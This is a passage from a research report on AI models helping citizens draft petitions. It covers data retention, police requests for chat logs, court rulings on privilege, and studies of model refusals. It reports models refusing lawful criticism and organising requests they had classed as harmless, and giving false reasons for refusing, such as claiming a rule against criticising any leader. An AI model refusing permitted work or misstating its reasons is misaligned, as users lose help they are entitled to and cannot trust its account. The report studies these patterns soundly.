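Public attention might make the county act faster, as it did with the pollution regulators. But he has hinted in public at corruption that he can't prove. Under a 2013 interpretation by China's highest court and prosecutors' office, a defamatory post can become a crime after 5,000 views or 500 reposts, so the attention that helps him also increases his legal risk. The assistant should suggest cutting the hint, since his claim for wages is just as strong without it.

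In the last version he drops the accusation, thanks the county for its hard work, and adds this:

> Forty of us are waiting for our wages. If you are one of them, add your name and phone number below, and let's all post this letter at 8 p.m. on Sunday.

This text is the most polite of the three and probably the most dangerous. It asks people to act together at a set time, and King and colleagues saw censors remove texts of this kind even when they supported the government. It makes the builder an organiser. It also gives the police a list of names and phone numbers, so the other workers now share a risk that was his alone. If all forty go to the petition office together, they break a Chinese rule that limits such a group to five representatives.

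In Thailand or Turkey, he would need to look instead for jokes about the king or the president, which are dangerous even in a letter with one signature. Taking out the Sunday deadline would not make such a letter safe.

An assistant can explain all this before he decides which version to send. Some models cite the danger as a reason to refuse, so he has to choose with less information.

### Where the copies are

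The builder's conversation with the assistant now contains far more than the letter. It may include the accusation he cut, the names of his colleagues and his question about whether he could go to prison.

The copy of a conversation nearest to the user is on his phone. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, found chatbot logs in 12 American court cases over two years. In many of them, police or opposing parties had found the conversation on the user's device, according to Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. Often the user had agreed to the search. In Missouri, a student suspected of damaging 17 cars let police look at his phone when they asked. On the night of the damage, he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him.

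The account holds another copy, which usually appears on every device where the user is logged in. Many assistants also have a memory feature that stores facts from one conversation for use in later ones. ChatGPT keeps saved memories separately from the chats, so if a user deletes a conversation about a strike, a note that he is planning the strike may remain. Sharing a conversation through a public link creates a further copy. In 2025 thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google searches because users had also ticked a box that made them searchable.

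If the builder uses a chat service run by a workers' charity, the charity may keep its own logs. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* encourages government agencies to send requests for a customer's data to that customer where possible. A small charity could therefore receive a police demand without having a lawyer to read it.

A developer can still hold a copy of a conversation after the user has deleted theirs. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, but for several months in 2025 a court order in a copyright case made the company keep deleted chats. Terms that Anthropic introduced the same year allow it to keep conversations for up to five years if the user lets it train models on them.

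The developer's country matters too. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, stores its app's data in China, where the law requires network companies to help the police. If the builder uses that app, the police don't need a foreign company's cooperation to get the conversation.

### Demands from the police

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests for user data. These requests can seek account details, such as a name and email address, or conversations, meaning the user's prompts and the model's replies. In an emergency, such as a threat to someone's life, a company may hand over data without the usual legal papers.

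| Company and period | Requests for account details | Requests for conversations | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

The 2024 figures come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for that period, and the latest from its *Trust & transparency* page. Requests for conversations grew elevenfold in a year and a half but are still rare relative to the number of users. OpenAI's report for the second half of 2025 shows that the company disclosed conversations from 84 accounts, or roughly one for every ten million of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users.

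These counts leave out phone searches. They also don't show what the police suspected the users of, so nobody can tell from them whether any request concerned a petition.

According to OpenAI (2025), American agencies need a warrant or its equivalent to get users' conversations from the company, but only a subpoena to get account details. An agency can also ask a company to preserve an account's data while it applies for a warrant. The company then keeps a copy of the chat even if the user deletes it from his phone. Anthropic received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025. Anthropic tells users about government requests unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency.

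Investigators can also start from a text and look for the account that produced it. In a child-abuse case that became public in October 2025, American agents used a warrant to ask OpenAI who had typed specific prompts that the suspect had described to an undercover officer. A government could in principle trace an anonymous petition the same way, though there is no well-documented case of this.

Sometimes the company goes to the police first. OpenAI uses software to scan conversations for signs of danger and passes some to human reviewers, who report a user if they see an imminent and credible risk to others. Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a Florida man who pleaded guilty after the company reported him for threats against his former girlfriend. Since July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has let it share consumers' conversations with the police on a "good faith belief", without a court order,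 according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*. A petitioner who types that he would like to burn the office down could attract a reviewer's attention, even if he was only venting before writing a civil letter.

### Whether the conversation is privileged

American courts generally can't make a lawyer reveal what a client said in confidence. Judges disagree about whether anything similar protects a conversation with an AI model.

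On 10 February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, let prosecutors read approximately 31 documents recording Bradley Heppner's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude on his own initiative to work out a defence and then passed the results to his lawyers. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, held that the documents were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to third parties, including government regulators. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged. Even if Heppner had typed in privileged advice from his lawyers, he gave up the privilege by sharing it. Rakoff left open whether the documents would have been privileged if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude.

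On the same day, Anthony Patti, a magistrate judge in Michigan, protected the AI materials of an employment plaintiff who had no lawyer. He relied on the work-product doctrine, which shields what people prepare for a lawsuit. The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes his reasoning that AI programs "are tools, not persons". On this view, typing notes into a chatbot doesn't disclose them to the other side.

Courts in Colorado, Texas and New York State had also ruled on AI chat records by June, as Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) report in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*. In the New York case, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for everything in a self-represented man's ChatGPT account, and the judge blocked the subpoena. Lee and colleagues think the rulings are compatible because Heppner was a criminal defendant who had lawyers and bypassed them. That explanation may be too simple, because Rakoff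 also found that Heppner had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, while the New York judge thought it entirely reasonable to expect some.

All five are trial-court decisions, so other judges may rule either way. The doctrine covers preparation for litigation, so an open letter or a pardon request may fall outside it. The prisoner from the drug case should talk to a lawyer before he or his sister types an admission of guilt into a chatbot, since prosecutors might read a draft that he decided not to send.

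Users can object to a demand for their data only if they know about it. In civil cases, OpenAI (2026) promises to notify them, where the law allows, before it discloses the data.

### Officials who use chatbots themselves

Some of the people who monitor dissidents also use AI models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement (NTD, *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*, 2026). In October 2025, it had described earlier bans on accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user wanted help with a proposal for a tool to scan social networks for political and religious content. Another tried to find out who was behind a petition in Mongolia, and according to OpenAI, the model provided only public information.

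These users couldn't see anyone else's conversations. They wanted a model to help them search what critics publish and the records the police already hold. Deleting her drafts doesn't protect a petitioner from this, because such a tool would search the petition itself and the names signed below it.

### What reduces exposure

Governments have jailed people over petitions, and courts have used chatbot logs as evidence. Many users fear that a government will search their chat history and punish them for a petition they drafted but never sent. None of the cases that Waldvogel and De Vynck describe involves a petition, and no well-documented case elsewhere matches this fear. This is only mildly reassuring, because security services seldom explain how they found someone. Belarusian police already search phones for subscriptions to banned Telegram channels, and a user's chatbot history is on the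 same phone.

| Step | What it helps with | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Leave names, workplaces and phone numbers out of the chat | A reader learns less about the petitioner and his colleagues | Hide the account holder from the developer |
| Turn off memory and training, or use a temporary chat | Fewer copies, which usually last a shorter time | Stop the developer keeping a copy for some weeks, or longer if a court orders it |
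| Delete the chat, the saved memories and the downloaded drafts | Someone searching the phone finds less | Remove copies that other people or companies hold |
| Lock the phone and refuse a search where the law allows | Prevents searches that rely on consent | Stop a search under a warrant, or protect someone whom police force to unlock it |
| Use a service based abroad | Local police may need a foreign company's cooperation | Protect the phone, or hide from the network that the user visited the service |
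| Run an open model on one's own computer | No operator or developer has a copy | Protect the computer, or match the best models on points of law |

Deleting records in reaction to a possible investigation or lawsuit is riskier than deleting them routinely. In a Michigan lawsuit, a tyre salesman asked ChatGPT whether his email provider could still retrieve a message he had deleted. His former employer found the question in a search of his devices, and the judge ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees because he had held back information. Someone who already expects an investigation or a lawsuit should ask a lawyer before deleting anything.

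Leaving details out is the most dependable of these steps, since it doesn't rely on a company keeping its promise or the police showing restraint. It limits the help, because an assistant can't check a deadline without the date or choose the right office without the place. But the assistant rarely needs to know who the petitioner is. The builder can give it the dates, the amount and the county, ask for blanks where the names should go, and fill them in by hand.

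## Which petition and protest requests models refuse

The builder can weigh those risks only if an assistant will help him. In tests published in 2026, whether assistants helped depended a great deal on which country the request named and whether the user wanted other people to join in. Results also varied between companies, and sometimes between models from the same company.

The requests in these tests mostly concern public political activity, such as strikes, signature drives, protest flyers and newspaper articles. None of the tests included a request for a benefit appeal or a private letter about unpaid wages. So the refusal rates apply much better to the builder's public call for signatures than to his letter to the labour ministry.

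### The same request about different countries

Liu and colleagues wrote requests that differed only in the names of two cities and a government. In one version, an ordinary citizen wants to organise a strike in Guangzhou and Wuhan against the Chinese government's new minimum-wage policy. In a second, the cities are Lyon and Marseille and the government is French. Another uses the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale to check whether naming any place makes a model more likely to refuse.

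The requests also varied in what the citizen wanted. Half asked for help recruiting residents for a peaceful, lawful action at the same time in both cities. This could be a protest, a signature drive, a boycott, a sit-in, a strike or a public meeting. The other half asked for help with an article or research brief that the citizen would write alone and publish in local newspapers. Within each half, equal numbers of requests supported and opposed the government's policy. With 18 policies, from pensions to voter ID, this gave 2 × 2 × 3 × 18 = 216 requests.

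Each request went to ten models in a fresh conversation, without standing instructions from an operator. Together, the four models from large Chinese developers refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about invented towns. The last two figures are close, so naming a real place seems to matter little unless it is in China.

| Chinese-developed model | Refused, about China | Refused, about a foreign democracy | Change when the user wants to organise others |
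|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 points |

Two AI models classified the replies, which could have introduced errors. But when people classified a sample of 480 replies without seeing the AI labels, the gap was still large (77.3% versus 21.6%).

Protecting the user could justify some of these refusals, but it can't explain all of them. Chinese police rarely permit public protests, so a promise that a strike in Guangzhou will be lawful gives little assurance, and a refusal might keep the user out of prison. But only half of the requests about China were for help with organising. Even if the four models refused every one of those, they must also have refused at least 72% of the requests for help with an article to reach 86% overall. By the same arithmetic,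 they refused at least 44% of the requests for an article supporting the Chinese government, which carries little risk to publish there.

### Organising and opposing

Across all three settings, the four Chinese-developed models refused these shares of requests:

| | Writing alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government's policy | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government's policy | 41.7% | 65.7% |

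On average, the models refused 27 points more often when a request involved organising people, and 15 points more often when it opposed the government. They refused to help organise people in favour of the government more often than they refused to help one person criticise it. Similarly, King and colleagues found that Chinese censors in 2011 removed posts that could bring people together, even if the posts praised the state.

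The censors, however, left a good deal of criticism online, while the models refused almost 42% of critical requests that involved no organising. That figure includes foreign and invented places, so the share for China alone must be higher. Liu and colleagues suggest that rulers and developers have different incentives. A ruler can learn from published criticism which officials are failing, whereas a company gains nothing from it and could get into trouble if its model writes something forbidden, so it is safer for the company to refuse too much.

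The average effect of organising combines models that respond differently. DeepSeek shows no effect because it refused nearly everything about China, whether or not other people were involved. A user who drops the call for others to join might therefore do much better with Qwen but no better with DeepSeek. The average also combines signature drives with sit-ins and strikes, which are riskier, so it may overstate how often the models refuse petitions.

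To check whether organising also raised refusals outside politics, Liu and colleagues added 12 requests about events such as a charity book drive or a tree-planting day. Organising raised refusals by 8 points for these events, but that is a difference of only two replies, with 24 replies in each group. The effect was 19 points larger for political activity, but with only four models, a gap of that size could be chance (p = 0.26 in the test that allows for differences between models).

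### American and small open models

The four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) refused 22.9% of the requests about China. They refused only 0.3% of those about invented towns and none of those about foreign democracies, a group that included the United States.

Almost all of those refusals were of requests to organise people. The published averages imply that the American models refused about 45% of the requests to organise people in China and about 1% of the requests for an article. They refused roughly two thirds of the requests to organise opposition there and less than a quarter of the requests to organise support. A dissident in Chengdu could therefore expect an American model to help her write an essay against pension reform, but probably not to help her gather signatures.

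The American models' refusals look more like concern for the user's safety than the Chinese-developed models' refusals do, because they fall mainly on what Chinese police are most likely to punish. The experiment can't show whether that concern is the reason for them. The average may also be a poor guide to any single American model, given how much the Chinese-developed models differed from one another.

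Liu and colleagues also tested two small models that anyone can download and run, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. These refused 36.8% of requests about China and 22.2% of requests about other places. They refused 48.6% of requests for help with organising and 5.6% of requests for help with solo writing. Someone who runs a small model on her own computer to keep her drafts private may therefore find it more likely to refuse to help with a campaign than a commercial American model, even if she lives in France.

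### Hedged help in Chinese

A builder in China would probably write in Chinese, so Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese translation on the four large Chinese-developed models. The effect of organising was about the same, at 29 points, but the gap between China and foreign democracies shrank from 62 points to under 20.

Some of that narrowing comes from how the study counts refusals. Liu and colleagues coded a reply as a refusal if it only sent the user to official channels, even if it contained no explicit refusal. The 86% for English therefore already includes such replies. The replies that became about ten times as common in Chinese gave part of the help, with heavy qualifications.

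If the builder asks for a letter that forty workers can sign, he might get two paragraphs on wage law, a reminder to express demands calmly, and a form letter with no place for anyone else's name. The study doesn't count this as a refusal because he received something, but he can't use it to organise anybody. When Liu and colleagues counted such replies as failures to help, the China gap in Chinese grew from 18 to 32 points, while the organising effect barely changed.

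Even on that stricter count, the gap is only about half as wide as in English. AI models coded the Chinese results provisionally, so the exact size of the gap could change. But anyone who checks the tested models only in English will misjudge how they respond to Chinese speakers.

### Refusing what the model has classified as harmless

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models refuse solo criticism because they misclassify it as organising. They gave the same requests to the four Chinese-developed models and asked them only to label whether each request involved mobilising people.

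DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi labelled every request. They correctly classed 95.2% of the requests for solo political writing as non-mobilising and 99.8% of the organising requests as mobilising. Each request appeared twice, with the question worded differently, and Doubao refused all 36 requests about political organising in China at least once. These accounted for 61 of its 62 refusals. It did label requests about a tree-planting day in the same cities.

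The three models that cooperated had refused to help with 20.6% of the requests they themselves labelled non-mobilising. The share was 35.1% for DeepSeek, 17.6% for Qwen and 7.9% for Kimi. These figures are rough because they match labels given in Chinese with refusals in English. But they make it unlikely that the models refuse to help with articles because they can't tell an article from a rally. A developer could probably train a model to permit criticism and block only organising, since the model can already tell them apart.

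Many models will help with a request they previously refused if the user rewords it. This mostly benefits people who are persistent or know how these systems work, because a frightened first-time petitioner is likely to accept the first answer.

### Chinese and American models overall

Several studies have tested whether Chinese-developed models refuse more political requests in general than other models do. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) found that they refuse substantially more, especially on topics that are sensitive in China.

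Liu and colleagues' own overall comparison is much weaker. To separate a special reluctance about politics from a general tendency to refuse, they matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 harmful non-political requests of similar severity. The Chinese-developed models refused 88.8% of the political requests and the American ones 64.7%, a gap of 24.1 points. For the non-political requests, the figures were 100% and 94.3%, a gap of 5.7 points, so the gap on political requests was 18.4 points larger.

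To see whether that could be chance, they tried every way of dividing the eight models into two groups of four. Of the 70 divisions, 17 produce a difference at least as large (p = 17/70 = 0.243). The difference also disappears (−0.9 points) when two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are left out.

This doesn't contradict Pan and Xu, because the political requests in the comparison came from would-be dictators who wanted help with things like rigging an election, censoring the press or planning a coup. Refusing these requests isn't censorship, so the comparison is a poor test of censorship whatever its p-value. The paired requests about Guangzhou and Lyon are far better evidence, since each model serves as its own control.

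### Flyers and poems about ten governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers China and four other restrictive jurisdictions: Cambodia, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. It compares them with Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, which either have no laws against criticising the authorities or don't enforce them. The Oversight Board is a panel that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. Meta funds it through an independent trust, and one of the ten models tested was Meta's, but the company had no part in the research.

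In March 2026 the Board's researchers asked each model for a protest flyer criticising a leader or institution, and for a limerick mocking the same target. They used four targets per country, such as an office, a named person, a ruling party and the government as a whole, and repeated each request five times. The models refused 14% of the requests about permissive countries and 34% of those about restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, countries and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries. That estimate is very uncertain because the test covered only ten countries (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 27.1).

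Behind the averages, the models behaved quite differently:

| Model | Refused, permissive countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an American model, had a wider gap than either DeepSeek model. Google's two models had very different results, so the developer alone isn't enough to predict how a model will respond. GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter of requests wherever the target was, which frustrates users but doesn't favour any kind of government.

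Local law can't explain the models' refusals about Taiwan, which protects political speech well yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other permissive countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% and 7.5%, respectively. Perhaps these models treat anything close to China's claim on the island as sensitive, but the Board didn't test that.

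Most models refused flyers more often than limericks. This fits the findings on organising, since a flyer can bring people to a protest and a limerick usually doesn't. The country seems to affect refusals only for critical material. When the researchers asked for a yes-or-no opinion about a government, the models declined 41% of the time for both groups of countries. They refused over 90% of requests to justify or joke about violence, with little difference between the two groups.

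When models did give an opinion, they were more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest if the government was restrictive. The model's reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of the 232 replies that said this about restrictive countries, compared with 12% of the 145 that said it about permissive ones. These mentions of risk often read as concern for the user, but the two DeepSeek models always said there was no good reason to protest against the Chinese authorities, while DeepSeek-R1 sometimes found good reasons to protest against the Saudi crown prince.

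### The reasons that models give

The explanation a model gives for refusing may be false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey. In one reply it wrote that it couldn't target political leaders and that this applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". Yet it produced all five flyers requested against President Trump and all five against King Charles III.

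Asked for a flyer against the King of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not write anything that "violates lèse-majesté laws". It made all five flyers against Erdoğan, although Turkey also imprisons people for insulting its president. Llama 4 Maverick often replied only that it couldn't help. Claude Opus 4.1 gave several objections in one reply, including that a flyer might put people at risk and that political activity was outside its role.

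The Oversight Board warns that these explanations don't reliably show what happened inside the model. A model generates an explanation as it does any other text, by producing words that fit, so it may cite a rule against criticising leaders because an assistant could plausibly have one. This can harm users who believe the explanation. Someone who reads that no world leader may be criticised probably won't think to ask another company's assistant, though two of the ten models in the test would have written the flyer every time.

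However, a user can check a danger that the model mentions. Thailand does jail people for insulting the king, whether or not that is why Gemini 3 Pro refused. The builder would want a warning about the legal risk of a public accusation even if the model then declined to write the post.

### What the flyer test leaves out

The Board concludes that models may be extending restrictive laws to people in free countries, such as a group in Brisbane who want to protest about events in China or Saudi Arabia. The researchers sent their requests from Australia, but nothing in the text the models received mentioned Australia. The flyer request began by saying that there was a protest in, for instance, Thailand, so a model could easily have treated the user as someone about to hand out flyers in Bangkok.

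A fairer test of the Brisbane case would put the protest in Brisbane and keep the Thai king as the target. If refusals fell sharply, the models would be reacting to the danger to protesters, but if refusals stayed the same, the Board's worry would be well founded. The limerick request is better evidence for the Board because it doesn't mention a protest or anyone's location.

The test also used only English and only two wordings for critical material. It accessed the models through the interfaces that programmers use, with the hosting companies' extra filters switched off and a standing instruction to follow the user's instructions exactly. Someone using ChatGPT or Gemini on a phone might get more or fewer refusals. The Board counted neutral or flattering flyers as refusals, which is reasonable for measuring help with criticism but makes the rates higher than if it had counted only explicit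 refusals.

The Board found refusals about democracies, while Liu and colleagues found none among American models. This may be because Liu and colleagues tested mostly newer models, and because their requests were about policies rather than leaders and institutions, as the Board's were. The daughter in Leeds wants to criticise a council's decision to close an advice centre, so her request is closer to those in Liu and colleagues' study, which American models never refused.

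### Help with breaking an unjust rule

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports a much higher refusal rate, 75.4%, for users who wanted to get round a rule. The rule was unjust or absurd, came from a body with no right to impose it, or ought to have had an exception for them. One user was a journalist under an authoritarian censor. These users weren't petitioning anyone, so the figure doesn't show how often models refuse to help people stand up to authority in general.

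Pattison and colleagues had a model write 1,290 such cases, including some where the rule was fair. They kept an unjust rule only if a moderate, impartial person would see at once that it was unjust. They collected 19,430 replies to the unjust-rule cases from 18 model versions in seven families, and 14,650 of those replies gave the user no usable help with breaking the rule.

The instructions for writing the cases expressly ruled out requests to draft a complaint or consult a lawyer, because these had filled earlier versions of the dataset and didn't test what the researchers wanted to test. The 75.4% figure therefore includes no petitions. It does include replies that declined to help with the evasion and suggested a legal route instead, which Pattison and colleagues classed as deflections. An offer to write an appeal would therefore count as a failure here, even though it is the right reply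 to someone who wants to appeal.

The boundary matters to some petitioners. The builder is petitioning if he wants a letter for five workers, the most China allows, to carry to the petition office. But if he asks how all forty workers can get around that limit, he is asking for the kind of help Pattison and colleagues tested, and a model will probably refuse.

Some refusals had a good reason apart from the rule. An automated check flagged 57.4% of the unjust-rule cases as needing knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to break into a computer system. But the models withheld help in 59.6% of the remaining cases.

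Models also often discussed what was wrong with a rule and still declined to help. In 57.5% of replies about unjust rules, the model considered whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. Liu and colleagues found something similar when models refused requests they had labelled non-mobilising.

More willingness to help wouldn't fix this by itself. Grok 4 helped in 58.0% of the unjust cases but also helped people break 33.5% of the fair rules. The GPT-5.4 models helped in no more than 10.8% of the unjust cases. Claude and Gemini models were best at telling unjust rules from fair ones, though Pattison and colleagues found that no model did it well. They used GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. Two human reviewers agreed closely with it on whether a reply helped, but thought it credited models too readily with having considered the rule.

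### Refusing rulers without refusing citizens

Some refusals protect petitioners. An official could ask a model to pick protest organisers out of video footage, or to score citizens and deduct points for attending unauthorised demonstrations. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios in which a government or company seeks undue control over people. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request that stated its purpose openly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 went along with half of these requests and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. AI judges scored the replies, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the scores against human ratings.

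Hall presents arguments for and against wanting these refusals. The argument for them is that a powerful model without the right values could become a tool of repression. The argument against them is that "streamlining content moderation" may be ordinary administration or the start of censorship, and a model usually can't determine which. If it refuses whenever a request could be misused, it becomes useless for most public work, and private companies decide what elected governments may do. Hall thinks both sides are partly right.

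Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, reports that Anthropic has used the eval to train and test Claude since Opus 4.8, under the name "Undermining liberal democracy". Such training could also affect petitioners, because it could teach a model to avoid a whole subject. A minister trying to find a strike's organisers and a worker trying to organise a strike will both write about strikes, cities, officials and lists of names. If the training contains many requests like the minister's and few like the worker's, the model may start to refuse both.

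Pattison and colleagues cite a study of 32 models that found similar spillover. Models with better safety scores also tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

Liu and colleagues' data allow a rough check, because the political requests in their overall comparison were adapted from Hall's. The same eight models therefore answered both rulers and citizens:

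| Developers | Refused, rulers' requests | Refused, citizens' requests about a foreign democracy | Refused, citizens' requests about China |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 64.7% | 0.0% | 22.9% |
| Chinese | 88.8% | 24.0% | 86.1% |

A model can evidently be strict with rulers and still help citizens, at least outside China. GPT-5.5 refused 89.7% of the rulers' requests and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 87.9%, about the same share as the Chinese-developed models. Neither refused any citizen who wanted to organise in a democracy. The table appears to support the worry because the group that refused rulers more also refused citizens more, but the American average covers a wide range of refusal rates.

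This comparison is between models that differ in many ways, and Claude Opus 4.7 came out before Anthropic began training on Hall's scenarios. Testing the same model before and after the training, with paired requests, would show what the training does. For example, a ministry might ask for a list of everyone who signed a petition and where they work, while the petition's organiser asks for a volunteer sign-up sheet. Hall doesn't report such a test, but it would be easy to run. The same pairs could also be used in the training, with a reward for refusing the ministry and for helping the organiser.

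An official could still pose as a citizen, but often that wouldn't help him much, because the two make different requests. A campaigner needs people to come forward, whereas a police force wants to identify people who haven't.

### Newer models and the developers' response

The Board published its results in July 2026. The Associated Press asked several AI companies about them and got no immediate reply (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*). Without their answers, outsiders can't tell which refusals are deliberate and which are accidents of training.

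Developers publish some figures on how often their models refuse harmless requests. Anthropic writes that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. This is encouraging, but the result comes from the company's own general test, which doesn't measure petitions or protests separately. A model could do well on it and still refuse most requests for flyers about the Thai king, because such requests would be a tiny part of any general test.

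The rates in this section also go out of date quickly. Newer versions have already replaced most of the models that the Board tested, so the 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not hold for the Claude that someone opens today. The differences between models in the same month are more useful to a petitioner, because if one assistant refuses a lawful request, another may well accept it. She can also ask for less at a time. The builder could get the wage claim drafted first, then himself write the two lines inviting his colleagues to sign it, once he has decided the risk is worth taking.

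## How governments, developers and operators limit what an assistant will write

Refusal rates measure how often assistants withhold help, but not who caused it. If a builder asks for a letter that forty workers can sign and gets a lecture on wage law, the cause could be the articles the model learned from, its later training, a line in an operator's instructions or a list of banned words. Someone can limit or change what he gets at six points.

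| Point of control | Who can act | What the user sees | What it can do to a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Governments and publishers, through what they put online; the developer, through what it collects | Nothing | Soften the wording about an authority |
| Later training | The developer, or anyone who retrains an open model | A refusal, a deflection or a milder draft | Stop a whole kind of request |
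| Published rules | The developer | A policy page that few people read | Set what training and enforcement aim for |
| Standing instructions | The operator | Usually nothing | Put a subject such as appeals off limits |
| Filters | The operator, the hosting company, or a government that requires them | An error message, or an answer that vanishes | Block a text over one word |
| Access by country | The developer or a government | A service that won't open | Stop every petition, however harmless |

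### State media in training data

A government can influence a model without contacting its developer. State media are free, plentiful and easy to collect, so they often end up in training data. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced this influence in China, starting with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

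They then searched 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long runs of the same words. About 1.64% of the documents matched, 41 times as many as come from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the text had spread by copying.

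Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues gave several of these models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that their training data included text from the articles.

The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases. Unscripted state news on similar topics and dates had a weaker effect. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, but a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is a democracy.

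The commercial models show the same pattern between languages. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. In a wider test of 37 countries, models tended to favour the governments of countries with little press freedom more in the country's own language than in English.

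Language differences alone don't prove that state media are responsible, because people who write in Chinese may think better of China for other reasons. The retraining experiment is better evidence of cause, but it used a small model and can't show how large the effect is in a commercial one. Solomon Messing, one of the co-authors, repeated the main tests on newer models and still found the pattern, with a correlation of −0.89 between a country's press freedom and how far answers in its language favour its government. The newer models also completed more of the state phrases.

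*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted only pages on state outlets' own websites. These make up 0.2% of Chinese web data, which fits the earlier result, since 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%. The share is much higher in languages with few web pages, at 7.8% for Belarusian and 17.8% for Uyghur. Nearly 60% of those pages come from outlets whose content a government controls, though not always the local government. Since 2025 the classification has counted the American government's foreign broadcasters as controlled, including Radio Free Asia, which has long criticised Beijing.

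In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, although all state media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to publishers blocking web crawlers, since pages from independent public broadcasters fell several-fold while pages from controlled outlets fell far less. Broadcasters may have good reasons to keep their work from AI companies, but doing so increases controlled outlets' share of the remaining pages.

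None of these studies tested petition writing. If the builder writes in Chinese, this would probably affect the draft's tone. The draft might thank the county for its constant care for workers, or describe the unpaid wages without making clear who owes them. He could ask for the same letter in English and compare the two. Assistants that search the web have a related weakness. Li and colleagues found that models given a country's state media shifted towards that country's claims in territorial disputes.

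### China's rules and refusal tests

China's central government also regulates models directly. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not universities or companies that use a model only internally.

Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. The law treats them as the producers of what their models write. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report the content to the authorities. It must also act against a user who is doing something illegal, for instance by warning or suspending him, then keep the records and report him to the authorities.

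Services with the "capacity for social mobilization" must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. King and colleagues found a similar concern with mobilisation in Chinese censorship. The measures do not forbid petitions. The builder's private wage claim should be safe, but an official could easily classify his call for forty workers to post at the same hour as a threat to stability.

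The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, turns these broad duties into tests. It lists 31 risks, from subversion to breach of copyright, and suggests an assessment with two banks of at least 500 questions each.

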